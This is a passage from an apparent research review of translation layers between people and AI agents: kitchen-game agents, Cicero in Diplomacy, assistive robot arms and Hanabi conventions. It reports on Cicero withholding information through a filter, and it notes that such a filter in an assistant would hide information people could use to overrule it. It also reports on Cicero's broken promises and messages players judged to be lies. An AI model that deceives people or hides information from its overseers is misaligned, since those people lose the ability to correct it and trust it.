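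1. The *Slow Mind*, GPT-3.5, works out what the person wants. After "chop some tomatoes", it should interpret "one more" as a request for another chopped tomato. It also writes replies and checks whether the agent has completed the request.
2. The *Fast Mind*, a smaller Llama 2 model, chooses one of 21 jobs, such as "chop lettuce" or "serve soup". It starts from the person's own words and switches to the Slow Mind's interpretation when that arrives.
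3. The *Executor*, a hand-written script, plans the route and carries out the job step by step.

A filter combines the Fast Mind's preferences with the designers' own estimate of each job's value. If $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the language model gives to job $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(a \mid s)$ the job's estimated value, the agent picks the job with the highest

$$\log P(a \mid s) + \alpha V(a \mid s).$$

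The weight $\alpha$ is smaller while a request is pending and larger once the agent has completed it. The agent therefore follows the person's wishes more closely during a request and otherwise does whatever the cooking task requires.

Liu and colleagues tested 30 commands that were hard to interpret. The full system carried out all ten commands that specified a quantity, nine of ten hints (such as a remark that a soup order was about to expire), and seven of ten ambiguous commands. Without the Slow Mind, it carried out six, six and three, respectively. Without the Fast Mind, it carried out four, six and seven, so the larger model understood the ambiguous commands just as well but was often too slow for the others. Without the Executor, the language model had to choose every step itself and couldn't carry out any of the commands.

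In the user study, 60 volunteers each played with three agents in one of four kitchens. Averaged over the kitchens, teams scored about 116 points with the full system, 81 without the Slow Mind and 69 without the Fast Mind. All three agents used the same script, so the difference comes from how well and how quickly they handled language and chose jobs.

In this study, unlike LLAMIA's, people and agents worked together in real time. But the translation was much easier, because the script has no private conventions and its 21 jobs already have English names. The language models only had to match a request to a name. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the script with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and more recent language models can write whole policies themselves. A trained policy's jobs might also need translating if it had learned habits that don't correspond to any English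 phrase.

### Plans in a negotiation

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. Nobody has to keep a promise, but a player can rarely advance without help. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero uses a planner to choose moves and a language model to write messages.

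The planner passes *intents* to the language model, which are lists of moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to. If an intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with that player's support, the language model might write a message asking for that support. The language model learned the probability $p(y \mid x, z)$ of a message $y$, given the game and conversation so far, $x$, and the intent, $z$.

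To learn this, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents. Bakhtin and colleagues had nearly 13 million messages from human games, but no record of what the players intended. Players' later moves are an unreliable guide to intent because people lie and change their minds. So Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed honest. For each message, this model predicted what both players would do if the conversation ended there in agreement, and the predicted moves were used as the message's intent. In a small test, they fitted the message's content in 97% of cases. Cope and McBurney later filled a similar gap by running their frozen agent on each recorded situation to get the message it would have sent.

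Messages from people affect the planner by changing its forecast of their moves. The planner assumes that player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected success against the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is what a model trained on human games predicts the player will do, given the conversation. A large $\lambda$ keeps the forecast close to that prediction, while a small $\lambda$ shifts it toward the actions that best serve the player's own interests.

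In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero forecasts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero forecasts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees only if France also moves its armies out of two exposed territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are.

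Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people who hadn't been told they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. An earlier planner trained by pure self-play had done poorly with several human players, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero's planner with a penalty for straying from human play. This had already removed much of the mismatch, so the language model didn't have to explain a strategy unfamiliar to people.

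The scores also don't show how much the messages contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested this with 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four had to stay silent. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points) over sending random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But copies of the same program can already predict one another quite well, so they may gain less from talking than people do.

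The same researchers ran 24 games with people, who knew that a program was taking part. They recorded each person's planned moves before the negotiation and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand. People succeeded with 21.1% of their suggestions to other people, whereas Cicero succeeded with 10.9%. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It was evidently a strong player that could express its plans in English, but it was worse than people at persuading others to change their plans.

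### What the language model leaves out or makes up

A fluent translation can contain invented details, as Levy and colleagues' captions did, and it can also leave out the point that matters.

To test for omissions, S I and colleagues had the chess players read a commentary and then estimate, on a seven-point scale, who was winning and by how much. The researchers compared these estimates with those of Stockfish, a different chess engine. In simple positions, the correlation was 0.82 after LLAMIA's commentary and 0.79 after the text version's. In complex positions, it was 0.69 after LLAMIA's commentary and 0.28 after the text version's, compared with 0.15 when players read no commentary.

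This is close to what Andreas and colleagues meant by semantic translation, except that it tests real readers, while Andreas and colleagues used a human proxy. The numbers are rough because only five of the positions were complex. The same players also judged each position after reading commentaries by different systems, so an earlier commentary could have influenced a later judgment.

The test can't detect invented reasons. A commentary might say that White is winning because Black's king is exposed, when the engine's assessment depends on a distant pawn. The reader would correctly conclude that White is winning but learn something false about the engine. The players' accuracy ratings can't detect this error either, since a reason can be true of the board without being the engine's reason. A researcher could test for invented reasons by altering the part of the engine's state that represents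 the king's safety and checking whether the explanation in the commentary changes.

Cicero's designers could check messages more directly, because an intent is an explicit list of moves. Experts read unfiltered messages generated in 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with Cicero's plan and 87% consistent with the state of the game. When the language model didn't receive the plan, the figures were lower, at 83% and 84%.

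Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added filters. One set of classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan and discarded 24% of all messages. If 7% of messages contradict the plan and the filter misses about a third of those, roughly 3% of the messages Cicero sends would still contradict it, or about four of the some 130 messages it sent per game.

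A third filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by telling a rival where it was about to attack. This deliberate omission makes sense in a game where every partner is also a rival, but the same filter in an assistant would hide any information the person might use to overrule it.

Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to compare the kitchen-game agents on whether their messages were accurate and matched their actions. The full system beat each of the others by more than 20 percentage points on both questions. Its design helped, because the Fast Mind read the Slow Mind's latest message before choosing a job when no request was pending. The agent's actions therefore tended to follow from what it had just said. But the volunteers only ranked the agents, and nobody counted false statements.

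Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to count broken promises in Diplomacy with a program that compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. About half of the flagged messages were false alarms, so the difference is uncertain, but nothing suggests that Cicero broke promises more often than people did. Players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They knew an AI was in the game and became fairly good at identifying which players it controlled, which may account for some of the distrust.

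## How do assistive robots translate a person's input into movement?

A person steering a seven-jointed robot arm with a two-axis joystick sends only two numbers at a time, while Cicero and the kitchen agent worked from whole sentences.

Standard arms use modes to translate a person's input into movement. One mode slides the gripper horizontally, another changes its height and heading, and another tilts it. Cutting off a piece of tofu and spearing it takes at least four mode switches. The user slides the fork over the tofu, switches modes to tilt the fork for cutting, switches again to press it down, again to tilt it upright, and once more to stab.

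### Learning the mapping from demonstrations

Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the modes with a learned mapping in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019), and Losey and colleagues developed it further in 2021. A caregiver, for example, guides the arm by hand through everyday movements such as reaching and pouring. At each moment the robot records its context $c$, such as its joint positions, and the movement $a$.

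An *autoencoder* then learns to compress these movements. It consists of two networks. The encoder turns a context and a movement into a two-number command $z$, called a *latent action*, and the decoder $\phi$ rebuilds the full movement from $z$ and $c$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \phi(z, c)\|^2 + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big).$$

The squared difference measures how far the rebuilt movement is from the demonstrated one. Because the networks can pass along only two numbers, those numbers have to capture what distinguishes one demonstrated movement from another in the same context.

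The KL divergence keeps the commands in a range that a joystick can produce. For each movement, the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the command, and the penalty grows as $\mu$ moves away from 0 and $\sigma$ from 1. On one axis with $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is 0 when $\mu = 0$ and 4.5 when $\mu = 3$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts in training. After training, the encoder is no longer needed, because the joystick supplies $z$.

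Losey and colleagues want the mapping to have four properties:

- *Conditioning*: the same input can produce different movements in different contexts. Pushing right might bring the fork closer to the tofu from a distance but start a cut once the fork is above it.
- *Controllability*: for any two states in the demonstrations, some sequence of inputs takes the arm from one to the other.
- *Consistency*: the same input has a similar effect in nearby states.
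- *Scalability*: a larger input produces a larger movement.

The decoder is conditioned on $c$, and accurate reconstruction helps with controllability. The KL term is meant to encourage consistency and scalability but doesn't guarantee them.

In simulation, giving the network access to the context greatly reduced its error. Losey and colleagues had a five-jointed arm trace a wave with a one-axis input, and compared their networks with principal component analysis, which gives each axis one fixed pattern of joint movement. An autoencoder that ignored the context had 98% of the error of principal component analysis, and one that used the context had 1.4%. Adding the KL term raised that figure to 3.7% and left the relation between input and movement about as regular as before, so this test gives little reason to include the term.

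A decoder with access to the context can also do much of the task itself. In a small test with one user, the arm reached for an electric drill by itself, and the joystick only determined where on the drill it gripped. The decoder had already learned the reaching movement from the training demonstrations. This layer is close to being a policy by the standard of the scrambling check.

### Picking up food and making a pie

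In the first user study, ten people steered a fork to a position above one of three pieces of food. They reached the right piece in 44 of 50 trials. Losey and colleagues compared this with HARMONIC, an earlier dataset in which 24 people did the same task using modes and varying amounts of automatic help. The new group succeeded more often than people using any of the older methods, and they finished faster, moved the joystick less and took a shorter path than people using the best of those methods. But different people used the new and old methods, which may explain some of the difference. The decoder had also learned from HARMONIC's demonstrations, all of which showed this task.

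The second study is a fairer comparison because all 11 participants used both methods. They made a mock apple pie by pouring eggs and flour into a bowl, adding an apple, clearing away containers and stirring. Direct control used two joysticks and a button that switched between moving and turning the gripper, while latent actions used one joystick and a decoder trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. Participants finished sooner, used the joystick less and found the task easier with latent actions.

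They nevertheless had no clear preference. Some said they enjoyed the greater freedom of direct control. One person accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and couldn't turn it back, because the decoder behaved erratically in positions the demonstrations hadn't covered. Behaviour cloning failed in much the same way near the pit in Cope and McBurney's driving game.

All these participants were non-disabled. For the 2021 paper, Losey and colleagues also worked with two disabled adults who use assistive devices to eat every day. Both cut tofu and assembled a dessert more quickly and accurately with latent actions than with a standard mapping. This was only a case study, but these two were the only intended users in any of the experiments described here.

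### Fitting the joystick to one user

Training doesn't determine which way the user has to push the joystick. One person may expect "down" to cut the tofu, and another may expect it to stab. In 2019 the researchers rotated the mapping by hand until it seemed sensible. The 2021 system instead fits a function to each user, $z = f(u, c)$, that maps joystick input to latent action. The decoder stays frozen, so this function is a translation layer in the strict sense.

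To collect data for $f$, the robot performs a movement and the user indicates which joystick direction should have caused it. People won't answer hundreds of such questions, so the training also uses movements without answers and penalises mappings that violate three common expectations. Pushing twice as far should move the gripper twice as far, pushing the opposite way should undo a movement, and the same push should do similar things in nearby positions. In simulation, ten answers plus 1,000 movements without answers worked almost as well as 1,000 answers. However, the simulated users shared all three expectations, and a real user might not.

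### Movements learned without a demonstrator

Many people want a robot arm so that they depend less on a caregiver, which makes a method that starts with a caregiver's demonstrations awkward. Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, let a simulated robot generate the training data instead. They assumed that people use an arm mostly to change things around them, and rewarded the robot for doing so:

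$$r(s) = \log \|s_O - s_O^k\| - \min_{o} d(s_R, o).$$

Here $s_O$ is the current arrangement of objects, and $s_O^k$ is the $k$-th most similar arrangement the robot has recently produced. The reward is therefore high when the objects end up somewhere new. If the robot has just been closing a drawer, opening it earns a higher reward. The other term deducts the distance from the gripper to the nearest object, since the robot has to reach an object before moving it. Mehta and colleagues then recorded the trained robot's behaviour and fitted a decoder to it with the same squared error as before. The method uses no human data, but it requires a simulation of the user's surroundings and accurate object positions.

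The researchers tested the decoder on a real arm with a simulated operator who always chose the best available input. Seven people provided demonstrations for comparison. In all four tasks, the decoder trained without people brought the arm closer to its target than one trained on hand-guided demonstrations. Joystick demonstrations produced the best decoder, unless the researchers added noise to them. In another task with three cups, the robot could reach only two until the researchers added human demonstrations to its training.

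Ten people then used the robot to clear a table and pour from a container into a bowl. They were faster than with direct control and changed direction less often, but their opinions were inconclusive. The robot had also learned to push objects off the table, because large changes in an object's position earned a high reward. Mehta and colleagues think such surprises confused people. Self-play creates much the same problem.

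### An interface learned from scratch

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) tried to learn an interface without demonstrations or answers from the user, and without being told what the user wanted to do. They compare the problem to receiving instructions from an extraterrestrial in an unknown language. They cite *Translating Neuralese*, which Dragan co-wrote, as related work.

Their system, MIMI, rests on the assumption that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. Someone with a confusing interface tries one thing after another. MIMI scores an interface by *mutual information*, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another, measured in bits. If $x_t$ is the user's command, $s_t$ the situation before it and $s_{t+1}$ the situation after it, the score is

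$$R = I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

The term $I(s_t; x_t)$ is high when the situation largely determines which command the user gives and the commands vary overall. Without the second condition, a user who gave up and always sent the same command would seem perfectly consistent. The term $I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$ is high when the command determines what happens next. This term alone wouldn't be enough, because it would also be high for a keyboard with scrambled letters, where each key still types exactly one letter.

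Writing $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, Reddy and colleagues simplify the sum to

$$R = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) = I\big(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})\big).$$

This simplification weakens their rationale. $H(x_t \mid s_t)$, which measures how erratic the commands are, is subtracted in one term and added in the other, so it cancels out. Suppose a user presses four keys equally often, which gives $H(x_t) = 2$ bits. If every key types a different letter, each letter identifies its key, and the score is 2 bits whether the layout is sensible or scrambled. If the four keys type only two letters, the score falls to 1 bit. Erratic commands lower the score only when several commands have the same effect, as in eye tracking, where many slightly different readings select the same button. It is therefore mainly up to experiments to show whether the score identifies intuitive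 interfaces.

Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to five existing datasets with more than 540,000 recorded steps. People had used their eyes or a keyboard to type, control a simulated robot arm or land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. In four of the five datasets, users tended to earn more reward with higher-scoring interfaces. The average rank correlation was a moderate 0.43. In every dataset, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average reward, though most datasets compared only two interfaces.

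In one of these results, from a Lunar Lander dataset, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The best interface prevented crashes by ignoring many of the user's commands, so a command predicted little about the next moment. It predicted more about the end of the game, because avoiding crashes gave the user time to influence the outcome. When the researchers compared each command with the end of the game instead, the correlation became positive. But they knew the rewards when they made this change, and someone using MIMI on a new task would have to guess the right time span.

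### A rotated mouse

In the live test, 12 people moved a cursor to a target while the program rotated their mouse movements by a hidden angle. After every ten attempts, the program estimated the mutual information from those attempts and chose another angle that looked promising. It tried at most 30 angles, which took less than half an hour.

By the end, people reached the target much faster than with random angles. The program usually settled on an angle near 0°, where the cursor follows the mouse, or near 180°, where it moves the opposite way. A designer would be unlikely to choose 180°, but people managed it by reversing their usual movements. One participant said 90° was the hardest.

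The score tracked performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87, although in theory it should be the same at every angle because every rotation gives each mouse movement its own effect. Users who lost control sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same effect, which would lower the score. The program also estimates mutual information with a small network trained for only 1,000 steps, which may favour interfaces where commands follow a simple pattern.

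Users also got better at working with a fixed angle within each set of ten attempts, and several described working out the rotation and correcting for it. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the interface. Participants gave MIMI 5.8 out of 7 when asked whether the system had improved, compared with 3.3 for the random angles. Their sense of being in control didn't differ significantly between the two.

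An interface with one adjustable parameter is also very small. In the largest test, which had eight parameters, the paper's first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures and after 200 games could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. A decoder for a seven-jointed arm has far more parameters, and Reddy and colleagues leave interfaces of that size to future work.

### Inferring the goal

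MIMI ignores what the user is trying to achieve, but a system that can work this out can also help with getting there. In *shared autonomy*, a person's input and an automatic policy jointly determine the robot's movement. The 2021 version of latent actions includes a standard form of it. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as the tofu and the glass, and a probability $b(g)$ for each. Every joystick input $u$ updates these by Bayes' rule:

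$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \propto P(u \mid s, g)\, b(g).$$

The arm then combines what the user commanded with a pull towards the likely goals:

$$a = (1 - \alpha)\,\phi(z, c) + \alpha \sum_{g} b(g)\,(g - s).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the user has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ the robot does. If two cups are equally likely to be the target, the robot's assistance pulls towards the point midway between them.

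This requires someone to list the goals in advance. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an unmodified large language model proposes them during the task. Given a description of the scene, it repeatedly suggests goals such as "open the oven". The program collects suggestions until at most 5% of them are goals that have come up only once, then drops those goals. New suggestions replace the old ones as the scene changes. Statisticians call this kind of method a *particle filter*, which tracks something hidden, here the user's goal, with a changing set of weighted guesses.

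The program uses the joystick input to update the weight of each proposed goal. It compares the direction of the input with the direction the robot would move to achieve that goal. The similarity $\text{sim}$ is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction, and the program multiplies the goal's weight by $\exp[\beta(\text{sim} + 1)]$. If two goals, a cup and an oven, start with equal weights, $\beta$ is 1, and the user pushes straight towards the cup and at right angles to the oven, the cup's share of the total weight rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two. Above 0.8 the robot begins to help, but it contributes only a tenth of the blended movement. It doesn't help if the user is moving away from every proposed goal.

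The language model also writes the code for each movement. When a user steers the robot through a task, the program records the path, and the language model uses it to write or revise the code. The model's weights stay fixed, so the system learns only by changing its library of code. The human data it learns from are the users' own corrections.

Twelve people tried the system in three scenes. For two of them, the researchers had supplied relevant code beforehand. In the third, the library started empty, so users had to do all the steering in the first round. By the third round, they completed every task. They completed about 67% of the tasks with a rival system that blends the joystick with a large pretrained robot policy. But participants repeated the tasks three times only with the new system, so some of its success may come from practice.

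The new system had similar success rates and times to plain joystick control, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 people preferred it to the alternatives. Some complained that the rival system "often resisted their inputs".

### A frozen robot policy and a person's corrections

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a large robot policy, π0.5, but leaves it unchanged. π0.5 is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. It succeeds in about 47% of attempts on one public benchmark. Song and colleagues noticed that it often approaches the right object but then fails at the moment of contact, for example by closing the gripper slightly too far to one side.

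In Assistron, the user speaks an instruction, and a frozen policy moves the arm towards the object. A small separate network monitors the wrist camera feed for signs that the gripper is about to grasp or release something. If it detects them and the policy is about to move the gripper, the system prompts the user to take over with a joystick. The user can also step in at any other time.

While the user is steering, the joystick counts as a measurement of the movement they intend. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the frozen policy gives to movement $a$, then after a command $u$

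$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\, p(a).$$

The likelihood $p(u \mid a)$ is a bell curve centred on $a$, whose width represents how imprecise the user's commands are. In a simplified case where the policy's preferences also form a bell curve, the result is halfway between the policy's movement and the user's if the two variances are equal. If the user's variance is a third of the policy's, the result is three quarters of the way towards the user's movement.

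A weighted average would give the same answers in that case, but not when the policy has two good options, such as going around a cup on the left or on the right. If the policy turns left while the person pushes right, averaging the two might send the arm into the cup, whereas Bayes' rule shifts the probability to going right. In a test with one drawer task, the Bayesian version produced shorter paths than averaging.

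For the main study, Song and colleagues recruited 17 able-bodied novices. The participants had seven minutes to open a drawer and put away four objects, including a grape and a tube of toothpaste.

| Control | Sub-tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 306 s |
| Frozen policy with spoken instructions | 13.7% | always ran out of time |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 325 s |

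Assistron did slightly worse than the joystick on both measures, but it took less effort to use. People gave input for only 56.5% of the time, including speech. That is about 183 seconds, 40% less than the full length of an average joystick run. Participants also reported less mental and physical effort. They rated Assistron as quicker than the joystick, although it wasn't, and trusted it less.

People who were slower with the joystick tended to save more time with Assistron (a correlation of 0.76). Part of this correlation comes from the comparison itself, because an unusually slow joystick run makes any second method look like an improvement.

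The layer needs no demonstrations from the user. The contact detector learned from recorded camera frames, which a program labelled by checking whether the gripper opened or closed within the next two seconds. But the frozen policy limits what the layer can do. Song and colleagues point out that local corrections can't reliably fix the robot's behaviour when the policy has misinterpreted the instruction, and that the method assumes the user wants a movement that is plausible under the policy. The frozen agent's vocabulary similarly limited Cope and McBurney's translator.

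### Training the assistant on five minutes of human input

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to add a small correction to each of the operator's commands. There is no pretrained policy to preserve. The assistant learns by trial and error in simulation, which requires a stand-in for the operator, much as researchers use models of human play to train partners for games.

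Sha and colleagues use a very simple stand-in for the person. They recorded less than five minutes of someone operating the arm. In the simulation, a program finds the most similar moments in the recording and replays the few commands that followed, with some random variation. The assistant's experiments can push the arm into positions the recording doesn't cover. Behaviour cloning, the obvious alternative, would again have trouble there, whereas the replayed commands at least come from a real person.

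The choice of simulated operator for training greatly affected how well the assistant worked. On the hardest task, threading a nut onto a bolt, the simulated operator made from replayed commands scored 0.16 alone and 0.81 with the assistant, on a scale where 1 is full completion. When the assistant was trained with a clone, every simulated operator it helped scored 0.02 or less. Assistance could also slightly lower performance, as when a near-perfect simulated operator's score for inserting a peg fell from 0.99 to 0.93.

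Sixteen people then used the assistant on a real arm, with its parameters fixed. Twelve novices inserted pegs and fitted gears, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Success rates improved in all three tasks, by as much as 30% for the nuts, and people reported a lower workload. But they steered with a scaled-down copy of the arm, which already specified the full movement, so the system only had to correct their input, not turn two numbers into seven.

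Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded people working without help. Users may change how they work once an assistant is present, as they did with MIMI, and five minutes of data recorded beforehand can't show what those changes will be.

### Commanding a robot and acting beside one

Assistron fits the definition of a translation layer quite closely. But the conversion is easier than in the message games because a joystick command is already a rough version of the movement the user wants. Both Song and colleagues and Fu and colleagues rely on this when they compare the command directly with possible robot movements. A message like "In the intersection" can't be compared with a movement this way because it describes the speaker's situation, and the listener still has to decide what to do. MIMI makes no assumption about what a command resembles, so it is closer to translating an unknown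 language, but it has worked only with very small interfaces.

The user also sees mistakes as they happen. If the layer misreads a push to the left, the arm moves the wrong way and the user can correct it immediately. Two drivers in fog don't get this feedback, so they may not discover a misunderstanding until their cars collide.

The user and the robot can conflict in shared autonomy. In simulation, Losey and colleagues had users head for one coffee cup and then change their minds. The longer users waited, the harder it was to switch to the other cup. Once the robot's confidence in the first goal was high, the decoder used the joystick only for fine adjustments near that cup, and no input led to the other one. The researchers solved this by rewarding decoders that always keep some input available for every goal. Similarly, Fu and colleagues keep the robot's share of the movement at a tenth,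 and Assistron lets the user intervene at any moment.

All these remedies give the person more control over the robot. Two independent actors, such as drivers in separate cars, can't take control of each other, so they have to resolve the same conflict by predicting or persuading each other. The success rates in these studies measure how well one person can control a robot through a learned layer, and provide little evidence about how well two independent actors would coordinate. A closer test would let the robot control its own arm, give it information the person lacks, such as which cupboard holds the flour, and set a task that needs both of them to act at once.

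## Which mismatches can a translator not repair?

When a person and an agent act independently, a translator can convert their signals but may not be able to make their plans compatible. How much it can repair depends on whether their conventions differ only in labels.

### Exchanged labels

A symmetry argument shows when a translator can restore an agent's full self-play score. This argument is an inference from a lemma by Hu and colleagues, who didn't apply it to translators.

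Let $\phi$ be a relabelling, which exchanges the names of situations, observations and actions. It is a *symmetry* of the game if the exchange leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, and so is exchanging red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does the same thing as $\pi$ under the new names:

$$\phi(\pi)\big(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)\big) = \pi(a \mid \tau),$$

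where $\tau$ is everything the player has observed and done so far. According to the lemma, relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score:

$$J\big(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)\big) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Suppose the agent learned $\pi^1$ with a partner that played $\pi^2$, and a person plays $\phi(\pi^2)$, the same convention with its labels exchanged. The agent and the person may score very little together. But a translator can reverse the exchange in everything the agent observes and apply it to everything the agent does. The frozen agent with its translator then plays $\phi(\pi^1)$, so the team gets the full self-play score.

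In the lever game, a translator can repair a mismatch between any two of the 1.0 levers by exchanging them. If the person pulls the 0.9 lever, no symmetry helps, because exchanging that lever with a 1.0 lever changes the payoffs. A translator could still learn to pull the 0.9 lever, but the team would then get 0.9, which is the most anyone can score with this person but less than the agent scored in self-play.

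A relabelling can also work without being a symmetry of the game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players get the same total reward by both choosing 0 or both choosing 1. The two choices lead through different states and give rewards at different times, so exchanging them changes the game, but it still turns one perfect strategy into the other.

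Muglich and colleagues also search for useful relabellings by trial and error, keeping two trained policies fixed and adjusting only $\phi$ to maximise the cross-play score of $\pi_i$ and $\phi(\pi_j)$. This amounts to learning a translator between two frozen agents, although they use the results to train new agents. If even the best relabelling found scores well below self-play, either the search failed or the policies differ in more than their labels.

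### Different plans

A game with two levers and two rounds shows a difference that exchanging labels can't remove. The players get 1 point in each round if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Treutlein and colleagues consider two conventions for players who matched in the first round. Either both repeat their choice or both switch. If players choose at random in the first round and after a mismatch, two repeaters or two switchers average 0.5 points in total. A repeater and a switcher average −0.5, because a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second.

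A policy that repeats its first choice of lever still does so after the levers are renamed. Muglich and colleagues note that the conventions of repeating and switching remain incompatible when the method allows only fixed relabellings of actions and observations. A translator that knew which round it was could convert one convention into the other by passing on the first choice unchanged and reversing the second, but it would then be making decisions itself and starting to replace the policy.

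In a hypothetical cooking task, an agent trained in self-play fills the pot, then waits beside it for its partner to put a plate on the counter. Its human partner also likes to fill the pot and never hands over a plate, so nobody serves the soup. Swapping the labels "plate" and "onion" doesn't help, because only a plate can hold soup. If the translator shows the agent a plate on the counter, the agent reaches for something that isn't there. If it turns each "wait" into the steps for fetching a plate, the translator is choosing the actions instead of the agent.

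The translator may have another way to repair this mismatch. In self-play, one network often controls both players, so the agent may also have learned to hand over plates. If the kitchen is the same from both sides, the translator could present the game as if the agent were in the other player's position. Otherwise, the translator could ask the person for a plate, which works only if the person agrees to change plans. The bound on lost reward that Andreas and colleagues proved doesn't help here, because it covers misread messages and the problem here is a missing plate.

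### Colour hints and rank hints

In Hanabi, swapped colour names seem to explain only a small part of the mismatch between separately trained agents. The rules stay the same under all 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, and Muglich and colleagues trained agents to play well with partners that used any of these arrangements. If colour names were the whole problem, these agents should have played well with one another, but they averaged 8.61 points together, compared with 23.81 in self-play. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 4.02 together.

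Agents trained with 11 learned relabellings, which didn't have to be symmetries, averaged 21.64 when paired with each other. A broader set of relabellings therefore seems to cover much more of the mismatch. But this result came from training new agents, so it doesn't show that a relabelling could connect two agents that are already trained.

Rearranging colours can't fix a difference in how players use the two kinds of hint. A hint can name either a card's colour or its rank, from 1 to 5, and players use hints both to point out a card to play and to warn that a card is worth keeping. Experienced players often use colour hints for playing and rank hints for keeping, but the reverse works equally well. Swapping the two kinds of hint isn't a symmetry, because "blue" and "1" usually mark different cards and give the partner different facts.

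Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, let a user choose between these conventions in plain English. Their method, InstructRL, takes an instruction, such as to play any card whose colour the partner has just named. For every pairing of a partner's last move with a possible reply, GPT-3.5 answers whether the agent should make that reply. The answers become a preference $p_{\text{LLM}}$, which is higher for moves that fit the instruction. In one version of the method, the agent then learns by choosing the action with the highest

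$$Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid \tau),$$

apart from occasional random moves. Here $Q$ is the agent's estimate of the score still to come if it takes action $a$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference. Hu and Sadigh halved $\lambda$ at regular intervals. The preference therefore steers the agent towards one convention early on, and the game's own rewards matter more later.

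Agents with the same instruction averaged about 23.8 points together, even when trained in separate runs. Hu and Sadigh then had ten people play three games each: one with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
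| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

Averages over ten games are rough because a lost game scores zero, but the difference between the last two rows is large. Following an instruction made the agent a better partner only when people knew what the instruction was. They could then adopt the agent's convention, which meant they did the converting themselves. If a convention fits into a sentence or two, explaining it may be easier than building a translator.

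Hu and Sadigh's appendix tests whether the same preference can adapt an agent that has finished training. They added $\lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}$ to the ordinary agent's fixed $Q$ values and paired it with an agent that had trained with the matching instruction. As $\lambda$ grew, the modified agent's self-play score steadily fell. Its score with the instructed partner rose at best from 21.13 to 21.30 for the rank instruction and from 21.86 to 22.04 for the colour instruction. Each score has a standard error of about 0.1, so these gains could be chance. Agents fine-tuned with the preference scored about 23.8 with such partners.

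The preference probably fails because the fixed $Q$ values still reflect the old convention. It can make the agent more likely to play a card after a colour hint, but it doesn't change the agent's estimate of what that hint implies about the card. It also treats all colour hints alike, so it can't help the agent choose which colour to name. The experiment shows that one crude, unlearned adjustment fails. A translator trained on the partner's games would have more information to use, though nobody has tried one on these agents.

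### Conventions that agents lack

A drop in score shows that two players have different conventions, but not what those conventions are. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduced a more direct measure for Hanabi, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used it to compare people with agents.

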